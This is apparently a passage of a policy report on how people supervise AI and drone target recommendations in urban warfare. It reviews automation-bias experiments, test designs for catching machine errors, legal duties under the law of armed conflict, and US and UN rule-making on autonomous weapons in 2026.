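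A confident label such as "armed hostile, 97 per cent" can make checking seem unnecessary, but after one obvious mistake the supervisor may stop believing correct labels too. The effect of shared expectations is harder to notice. If everyone has been briefed that fighters hold the block, an engineer may set the software to flag long objects readily, and the officer may see a rifle for the same reason. Confirmation bias, which contributed to the Kabul strike, can then add to automation bias. The same officer might have dismissed a correct alert if briefed that the fighters had left.

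### Random advice from a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how readily people change their minds when a robot disagrees. Volunteers acted as drone operators over 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

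A robot, which had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, then gave its own opinion. It actually agreed with the volunteer half the time, regardless of the right answer. The volunteer answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Volunteers were not told during the task whether their answers were right.

| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135 | 423 |
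| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred about as often to a robot on a screen as to a life-sized one in the room. Online participants changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for a talking humanoid. A military display with no face or voice could therefore have much the same effect.

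When the robot happened to agree, volunteers who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. When it disagreed, volunteers were more likely to change their answer if they had been unsure. They were less likely to change it if they had first identified civilians than if they had identified enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

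Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that volunteers might have noticed that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. But 12 rounds gave them little chance to do so. Suppose a volunteer is right 72 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, he would expect to disagree with it in about 37 per cent of rounds, or four or five out of 12, so six disagreements would not look suspicious. When they disagree, the volunteer has only a 39 per cent chance of being right on these assumptions, so he should change his answer.

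The volunteers may have believed too easily that the robot was good at the task, rather than reasoned badly from that belief. In the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, without having seen any results. An army can address this by showing supervisors how often the machine has been wrong in conditions like theirs. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes earlier studies in which people learned the right answer after each decision and were more willing to trust accurate machines than inaccurate ones.

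### What nine thousand civilians did

Holbrook's volunteers had to remember a symbol, whereas Horowitz and Kahn's survey used a task that people could check for themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

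In most rounds, the person then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change his answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

People changed their answers somewhat more often in harder rounds and when the adviser was supposedly well tested. The harder rounds hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time, so the experiment does not separate the effects of time pressure and a poor picture. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

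In the best-known result, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. If they are right, a one-day course on AI could make a supervisor more likely to defer to AI.

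But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The curve shows how much people relied on the machine, and a low rate could mean good judgement or stubbornness. To tell them apart, researchers have to count separately how often people followed wrong advice and how often they refused right advice.

### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues measured how often future officers followed wrong AI advice. In May 2025, they gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3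 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets were apparently no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures are doubtful, because the cadets' count seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they report 516 of these for the cadets. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of those rounds came with AI advice, which gives only about 519 trials with advice of any kind. Some of the supposed rejections may therefore be trials in which the cadet was right the first time and had nothing to change.

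The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is more convincing, but military training may not explain it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers, and got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove training was the cause.

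The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description hardly affected the matched civilians. In the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so the label could mislead a cadet who relied on it. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be if the description were true. An army that teaches officers to trust tested systems has to make sure that the testing was honest and that the test conditions resembled the street where they will use the system.

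Longer experience with a machine does not necessarily make people resist its advice. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises. The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the choice with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human.

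The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. Several had written that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the robot group changed their answers about as much as the other group. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have reconsidered on their own. The dilemma also gave cadets the facts and asked for a value judgment, whereas the officer on the invented block has to work out whether the man is a fighter.

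Experiments on civilian volunteers can show that advice changes people's judgements and which display features make this more likely, but they can't measure the error rate of a trained supervisor, who knows his system, answers to a commander and may have friends in the street below. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for junior personnel identifying aircraft, but the West Point results make that harder to assume. Cadets are a closer match than the public, but they were still students answering a survey in safety. None of these four studies tested how fatigue affects people's use of advice.

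### Decisions made beforehand

Even an alert supervisor cannot judge every action of every machine. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, offers an account of control that allows for this. Under this account, people must have enough time and information to make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines must make none of these decisions, but may carry out ones that people have already made.

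The simplest example from van Diggelen and colleagues is a guided torpedo. The crew decides to attack a ship, and the torpedo carries out the decision. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship is a less clear case, and a robot boat with orders to destroy anything it classifies as a threat is less clear still. The more a machine has to interpret its instructions, the more it decides for itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary and that experts have to judge each case.

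Deciding beforehand gives a commander time to consider what to do if, for example, children appear, and it also saves work. In a trial by van Diggelen and colleagues, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with an unarmed robot dog. Some said that human control was important but should not require them to approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when they did not know what the robot was doing out of sight.

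The objection is that the street may have changed since the commander decided. Suppose he authorises an attack on a house he has good reason to think contains only fighters, and each minute there is a 2 per cent chance that a civilian enters. After half an hour, the chance that at least one has entered is about 45 per cent. A machine that attacked then would be carrying out a decision the commander might no longer make.

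One response is to attach conditions, so that the machine returns the decision to a person if, for example, it detects a child. This works only if the commander thought of the condition and the machine can recognise it. A time limit is cruder but doesn't require the machine to recognise anything. If the authorisation lapses after five minutes, the chance in the same example is under 10 per cent. Someone then has to renew it, which brings back some of the workload, and may do so without looking.

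Another reply is to limit such decisions to places that change little. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that can fire by itself at fast incoming missiles over open water. They suggest that a force might allow armed ground robots on open battlefields and ban them in towns. This is the strongest reply, but it accepts the objection for an inhabited block. A commander can still decide many things there beforehand, such as where a drone may fly or which buildings nobody may attack, but the decision to fire at a person depends on facts he will not have until the time of the attack.

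Van Diggelen and colleagues' definition is also hard to apply to machines that only advise. It rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would forbid software that picks which image an officer sees. They clearly do not intend that, since they approve of decision-support systems that work closely with a person. So it matters how far the person still exercises their own judgement when a machine influences them, and a force can measure that.

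### A test with twenty wrong proposals

Suppose that during an exercise, an army gives a supervisor 100 proposals to attack, 20 of them deliberately wrong. In some of the wrong ones, the target is a resident carrying a pipe. In others, the sighting is an hour old or there is a family in the room below. The supervisor approves 78 of the 80 correct proposals and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

He has agreed with the machine 92 per cent of the time, which might sound like a sign of good teamwork. But he has caught only six of its 20 errors, or 30 per cent, and 14 of his 92 approvals, about 15 per cent, are wrong. It helps to compare him with someone who approves everything and with a more cautious colleague:

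| Supervisor | Right proposals approved | Wrong proposals approved | Agreement with the machine | Errors caught | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| The supervisor tested | 78 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 92% | 30% | 15% |
| A cautious colleague | 70 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 74% | 80% | 5% |

The supervisor prevents six wrong attacks, but he misses most of the machine's errors. Counting correct decisions would obscure this, because he makes 84 and his colleague makes 86. The colleague prevents ten more wrong attacks but also refuses eight more sound ones. Whether that is better overall depends on the consequences of a refusal. If it means looking again in two minutes, it may do little harm, but if soldiers are under fire from the target, it may lead to deaths.

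The army also needs to know why he missed the 14. It could show him, or a similar supervisor, the same kinds of pictures without the machine's advice. If he recognises 15 of 20 unlawful targets, the advice is making him worse. If he recognises only six, the pictures are too poor or he lacks training, and telling him to trust the machine less will not help.

Evaluators can use the same method to test whether supervision meets the standard of meaningful human control. If the supervisor catches 6 errors with ten seconds for each proposal and 15 with a minute, ten seconds was not enough time. If he does better with the full video than with a cropped picture, the cropped picture left out information he needed. To find out whether he could refuse, the evaluators can ask which approvals he had doubts about. They can also have his commander press him for quick results in half the trials. If he catches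 fewer errors under that pressure, he is less able to refuse in practice than his orders allow.

van Diggelen and colleagues propose measuring whether people feel in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethically right. The feeling of control is the weakest of these as evidence of safety. Holbrook's volunteers grew more confident whenever a robot agreed with them at random, so a supervisor could miss 14 errors and report that he had been in charge throughout.

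Twenty wrong proposals are too few to judge one person precisely. If he catches six, his long-run rate of catching errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. With 100 wrong proposals and 30 caught, the range narrows to about 21 to 40 per cent. Keeping the proportion of errors at one in five would then require 500 proposals, or more than four hours of work at 30 seconds each.

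The proportion of wrong proposals also matters. If only 2 per cent of a machine's proposals were wrong in service and the supervisor still caught 30 per cent of them, about 1.4 per cent of his approvals would be wrong, not 15. But he might catch fewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varied. A test full of errors may therefore overstate how many he catches in service, especially if he knows it is a test. An army could run a second test with rare errors during an ordinary exercise, while he supervises his usual number of machines, since that number affects how long he can look at each proposal. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the second test would need 1,000 proposals to include 20 wrong ones.

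### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to show where a report came from and how old it is. A supervisor who reads "Drone camera, 50 seconds ago, not seen since" has a reason to ask for another look. If each label takes three seconds to read, reviewing 100 proposals takes five minutes longer. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, the cadets' response to the description of testing suggests that trained people use information about a source. This evidence is only indirect, because the study did not test the age of reports.

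A display can also show the evidence against an attack beside the evidence for it. For the man on the roof, the evidence against might be the washing line and that he has not reacted to the soldiers. According to Kahn and colleagues, a review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. After seeing cadets follow one recommendation and then its opposite, Tossell and colleagues recommended showing competing values together, but they did not test such a display. Reading both sides might take ten seconds and may lead the supervisor to refuse some sound proposals.

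A popular idea is to ask the supervisor for his own judgement before he sees the machine's. At ten seconds each, this would add about 17 minutes to 100 proposals. It is not enough by itself, since Holbrook's volunteers all recorded a first answer and still usually reversed it when the robot disagreed. They might have given way more often without that step, but the study had no comparison group that saw the robot's advice without answering first. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overtrust. Recording a first answer also lets evaluators see when someone changed their mind after seeing the machine's answer.

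Adding a second reviewer takes more staff time. Suppose a colleague checks the 92 proposals that the first supervisor approved, catches 30 per cent of the remaining errors and is just as ready to approve sound proposals. The number of wrong attacks falls from 14 to about ten, and two more sound proposals are rejected. At 30 seconds per proposal, the colleague spends 46 minutes on the review. As with two detectors, the gain will be smaller if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The human adviser in Tossell's study swayed cadets about as much as the robot did, so the second reviewer should judge each proposal before learning what anyone else thinks.

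The system's default when nobody answers in time also matters. Suppose the supervisor runs out of time on 20 proposals, four of them wrong. If the system goes ahead by default, there are four wrongful attacks. If it holds fire, there are none, but 16 sound attacks are late or never happen, and some of the fighters they would have targeted may kill soldiers or civilians. The Patriot accidents illustrate the danger of favouring the automatic setting. There is a strong case for holding fire by default on an inhabited block, while soldiers under attack keep their usual right to defend themselves.

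Logging adds almost no work for supervisors if the system records what was on their screens, how long they looked and what they decided. Reviewing the logs afterwards cannot save the person who was targeted, but it can show that approvals which took 20 seconds in the first week take three in the fourth. Someone has to read the logs and watch the video, because three seconds may be enough to assess a tank in a field. Supervisors who expect blame may also wait before pressing the button to make the log look better.

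If a supervisor normally spends 30 seconds on a proposal, the three safeguards (the source line, the contrary evidence and the first judgement) together raise that to 53 seconds. In ten minutes he can deal with 11 proposals instead of 20. Unless the force finds more supervisors or sends them fewer proposals, the other nine will wait, and he will be under pressure to skip the safeguards.

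## Legal duties and accountability

A supervisor who skips safeguards to clear a backlog of proposals may break the law as well as make mistakes. Under the law of armed conflict, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. The fullest version of this duty is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

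More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, China, Russia, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey have not. The treaty applies mainly to wars between states, so it did not govern the war against the Taliban in 2010. Customary law, meaning the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, includes many of the same requirements. The US and Israel accept that customary law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm, and that it requires precautions, but they do not accept every detail of the Protocol.

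### Doubt and expected harm

Article 51 of the Protocol protects civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. Article 52 protects their property, but a building loses this protection if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage. Under Article 50, soldiers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for homes, schools and places of worship, so soldiers may not treat a flat as a firing position just because a sensor has detected movement in it.

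The Protocol does not define how much doubt is enough to presume that a person is a civilian. On the crowded block, a man whom one detector had flagged still had a 73 per cent chance of being a civilian, which is doubt by any standard. Two independent flags reduced this to 13 per cent, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applied only to substantial doubt remaining after a commander had assessed the available information, and that it did not override the commander's duty to protect his troops.

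The US long denied that customary law required commanders to presume that a person is protected from attack. Since the Pentagon revised its law of war manual in 2023, US commanders have had to presume this unless the information available at the time indicates that the person is a lawful target. The manual does not specify how strong that information must be, but no version of the rule allows a commander to treat someone's presence in an area as proof that they are a lawful target. Civilians who ignore a warning to leave keep their protection, so a commander could not lawfully declare everyone still on the block a target.

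Even when the target is lawful, Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The expected harm includes harm to people nobody has seen. In the earlier drone search example, about one "empty" flat in ten had someone inside. If an attack on the roof would wreck four flats that the drone had reported as empty, and occupied flats hold three people on average, the officer should expect about 1.2 people to be inside. The officer has to weigh this figure, but it does not settle whether the attack is lawful, because the law gives no formula for comparing civilian lives with military advantage.

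Civilians still count in this assessment when an enemy commits crimes. Even if the Predator crew at Uruzgan had been right about human shields, the assessment would still have had to include the children.

### Who has to check

Article 57 places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the example of the invented block, these include the battalion officer who approves the mortar fire and probably the company commander who requests it. The drone operator does not decide on the attack, but other parts of the article affect him. They require a force to take constant care to spare civilians in all its operations, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive.

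| Person | What he may know | What the law requires of him |
|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | There is a washing line beside the man | To take care to spare civilians, which in practice means reporting doubts and calling for a halt if a resident appears |
| Analyst | Two reports came from the same observation | The same care, which includes passing on any doubt that would affect the decision |
| Battalion officer | The label, the likely effects of the weapon and whatever else he asks for | To verify the target, choose a weapon that limits harm and refuse an unlawful attack |
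| Mortar crew | The coordinates | To stop when told that the facts have changed, and to refuse a plainly unlawful order |
| Software supplier | How often the detector mistakes pipes for rifles | No duty under Article 57 to verify the target, though a contract or national law may require disclosure of faults |

A rifleman who hears the drone's report still decides for himself, at the last moment, whether to shoot at the man. If he can see that the man is holding a pipe rather than a weapon, the report does not excuse him for shooting.

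Lawyers judge these people on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. Britain's 1998 statement refers to information "from all sources" reasonably available to commanders. If the battalion officer has a working radio, he can ask the operator and learn about the washing line. If the network gives him no way to reach the operator, he is much harder to blame for not knowing, and an investigator should ask who designed the network that way.

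### Whether a drone changes what is feasible

Britain and several other states define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. The same standard can therefore require more of a company that has a drone. A company with only binoculars might comply by using them. But if a company has a drone overhead with twenty minutes of battery left, and nobody is under fire, an officer would struggle to justify attacking without another look.

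In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct his forces to use available technical means to identify targets. It also accepted that commanders and aircrew need some discretion over which resources to use.

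This discretion matters if the company has only one drone and another platoon is under fire two streets away. Diverting the drone to check the roof again could get soldiers killed. The commander might reasonably leave the drone where it is, but he would then have to decide about the roof on weaker evidence, and the doubt would remain. He could wait, or send a squad to look.

A large number of machines can also make checking harder. A supervisor with six seconds to check each picture may be doing all he can, but someone else assigned him a hundred drones and no assistant. Article 57 also applies to planners, so it seems reasonable to ask whether a smaller workload was feasible. There is hardly any case law on this, and a planner could reply that fewer drones would have found fewer civilians.

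Drones may also affect the duty to warn. International humanitarian law requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A force that has a drone with a loudspeaker has less justification for not giving a warning, although a warning would defeat the purpose of an attack on fighters who could leave.

### Mortars and the 2022 declaration

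In Dublin in November 2022, more than 80 states endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. They included the United States, Britain and South Korea, but not Russia, China or Israel. The declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states promised to restrict or refrain from using such weapons in populated areas, "as appropriate", when their use could be expected to harm civilians. They also promised to take account of indirect effects they could reasonably foresee, such as a hospital losing its water supply after a shell breaks a pipe.

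This affects how an officer uses a drone's report, because an accurate sighting does not make the weapon accurate. Suppose a drone locates the man on the roof to within a metre, but half of the mortar's rounds land more than 30 m from the point at which the crew aims. The officer should then consider a more precise weapon, or soldiers with rifles. The drone can also help to carry out another of the declaration's promises, to assess the damage afterwards where feasible.

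In South Korea's exercise in October 2026, a drone sighting led to 120 mm mortar fire on a training ground. If the army did the same in a town, it would have to explain how it had applied the declaration. But the declaration's phrase "as appropriate" lets each army decide when restraint is needed, and no court enforces the commitment.

### When each person held part of the information

Suppose the mortar round kills a resident who was fixing an aerial. The operator had noticed the washing line but thought someone else would check. The analyst had merged two copies of one report. The officer approved a target labelled as armed on his screen, and the crew fired at the coordinates they received. The supplier had found in tests that the detector often mistook long objects on roofs for rifles, and had mentioned this in a manual that nobody at battalion had read. People who believe there is an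 accountability gap argue that such a death can be wrongful without anyone being answerable for it.

The argument is strongest in criminal law. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must prove that someone charged with attacking civilians intended to attack them. The US, Russia and Israel are not parties to the treaty. An officer who honestly believed the man was a fighter lacks that intent, even if he was careless. In *Galić*, a case about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough, but ordinary carelessness is not.

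A commander can also be guilty if he failed to act when he knew, or should have known, that his subordinates were committing crimes. This applies only if at least one of them committed a crime.

Dividing the work among more people can make it harder to find anyone at fault. Suppose five people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of making an innocent mistake, and any one mistake is enough to direct the attack at the wrong person. About 23 per cent of attacks would then go wrong, but an investigator would find that each person was right 95 per cent of the time.

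Suppliers are harder still to hold responsible. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over design faults. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. In the invented example of the block, the supplier could cite its manual in its defense.

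The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also limits what an AI supplier to the US military can do after discovering a fault. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. There are good reasons to stop a company switching off a tool during a battle. But if the supplier learns that its detector mistakes pipes for rifles, it can only tell the government, and officials become responsible for what happens next.

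The opposing argument is that the law already places responsibility on people. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander "remains accountable" for the lawful use of force, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. Gunners have fired at targets reported by distant observers for more than a century, so divided knowledge is not a new problem. In the Kabul strike, people made every decision and still nobody was punished, so autonomous weapons did not create any accountability gap in that case.

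Accountability can also take forms other than criminal punishment. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it, even if no one proves that a particular soldier was guilty. Armies can also discipline people for carelessness that is not a crime, as the US did after Uruzgan. Logs of what was on the officer's screen can help them do so fairly.

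These replies show that the law assigns duties, but not that anyone enforces them. A bereaved family can rarely bring a claim against a foreign army, which holds most of the evidence. Criminal law deliberately leaves honest mistakes unpunished, and it would be unfair to convict an officer just so that someone is blamed for a death. The more serious gap is in accountability short of prosecution, when an army neither compensates the family nor corrects the process that led to the death. If the drone is unarmed, a person always makes the decision to fire, and an investigator can at least ask him what he knew, though he may truthfully answer that he relied on everyone else.

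### Weapon reviews and unarmed machines

Legal reviews of new weapons could reveal some faults before anyone dies. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The US is not bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. States do not have to publish their reviews.

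A drone that carries only a camera is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so a state can easily leave it out of a legal review of weapons. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. It cannot hurt anyone by itself, but it can change how a force conducts attacks, which might make it a new method of warfare. If a state reviews only the mortar used against those targets, its lawyers will study the round's effects but have no reason to ask how often the software mistakes a pipe for a rifle.

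A review can also go out of date after a software update. If an engineer lowers the score at which the detector flags someone, false alarms may rise sharply while the equipment looks the same. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a Pentagon announcement intended to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and safety officials must not repeat a review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The rule against repeat reviews may be sensible for weapons aimed at drones, but if the Pentagon applied it to software that flags people, someone would have to recognise that a new threshold, or a move from an empty district to a crowded one, was a material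 change.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has a separate policy for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (Department of Defense, January 2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. A weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected counts as semi-autonomous, even if software found those targets and pointed them out.

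The directive excludes unarmed platforms and unguided munitions. If an unarmed drone uses recognition software to find a man on a roof and a crew fires an ordinary mortar round at him, the directive covers neither the drone nor the mortar. It would apply if an armed robot used the same software to find the man and show him to its operator, although in either case he could die because the software mistook a pipe for a rifle.

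Without this exclusion, officials could end up reviewing everything that might inform an attack, including weather forecasts and ordinary radios. A broader scope could also delay drones that help soldiers notice civilians. But a rule could cover software that labels people as threats or recommends them as targets without covering every camera. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain as a weapon system. That would bring the software under review, though someone would have to decide where the chain begins.

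The directive was due for revision in 2026. On 5 June, in NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by late November. It may have an unpublished one, since DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

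NSPM-11 is broader than the directive in one respect, because it requires every AI system that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable, which would include software that only advises. But its paragraph on accountability deals with free speech, surveillance and the privacy of Americans, and does not mention mistaken attacks.

### Guidelines for software that only advises

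For now, much of the US guidance on such software is weaker. In 2021, the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including monitoring systems while they are in use. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Those 10 projects included work on identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions.

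According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after its release. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps, so these answers do not show that the finished systems will be unsafe. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the principles are set out in a memo, not a department instruction.

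The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That sounds closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the chapter can both be true, because the chapter describes a possible future.

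Congress may set a broader rule. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This could cover an unarmed system that recommends targets. However, the draft does not specify what the judgement should involve, so an officer who glanced at a label for three seconds might meet the requirement.

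### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. According to a United Nations document, their group of experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

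The parties then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Early on 21 November, after negotiating through the night, they announced a compromise. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that work will continue for another two years. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, which could include a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

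The United States had proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia also dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits. The United States and Russia both argue that existing law is enough. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that Israel joined them in opposing the plan for binding rules.

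About 100 states wanted such rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, and Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee could adopt the resolution by majority vote, whereas in Geneva a few states could block negotiations by objecting.

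The ICRC regretted the outcome. Anews reports that the ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict all others. Hinds said that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that better technology could not change this. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which has similar aims, called the mandate "watered-down". Before the conference, it and Amnesty International had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

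Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. But the same states can block it in 2028. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, said in March that without agreement some countries might pursue a separate treaty elsewhere. Such a treaty could come sooner and be stricter, but it would not bind states that refused to join.

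### Would the proposed rules cover an unarmed drone?

The draft that experts discussed in March concerned systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Human Rights Watch and its partners similarly define autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. Neither definition covers the drone above the invented block, because it engages nobody and a person decides whether to fire. Neither covers a decision-support system that recommends the man on the roof to an officer as a target.

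These definitions also leave out many armed drones. Alabama Public Radio reports that the UN attributes 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, which people still control, if very remotely. A treaty limited to weapons that choose their own targets might prevent worse harm, but it would do little to prevent deaths like these.

An unarmed machine could come under the rules if it were part of a larger automatic system. If a force connected the alley sensor to a gun that fired whenever the sensor detected footsteps, the two together would select and engage targets without human intervention. If a soldier had to press a button before the gun fired, the system might fall outside the definition, even if he pressed it every time without looking, so a state could avoid the rules by adding a button. To prevent this, the experts would have to add a requirement like meaningful human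 control to the definition.

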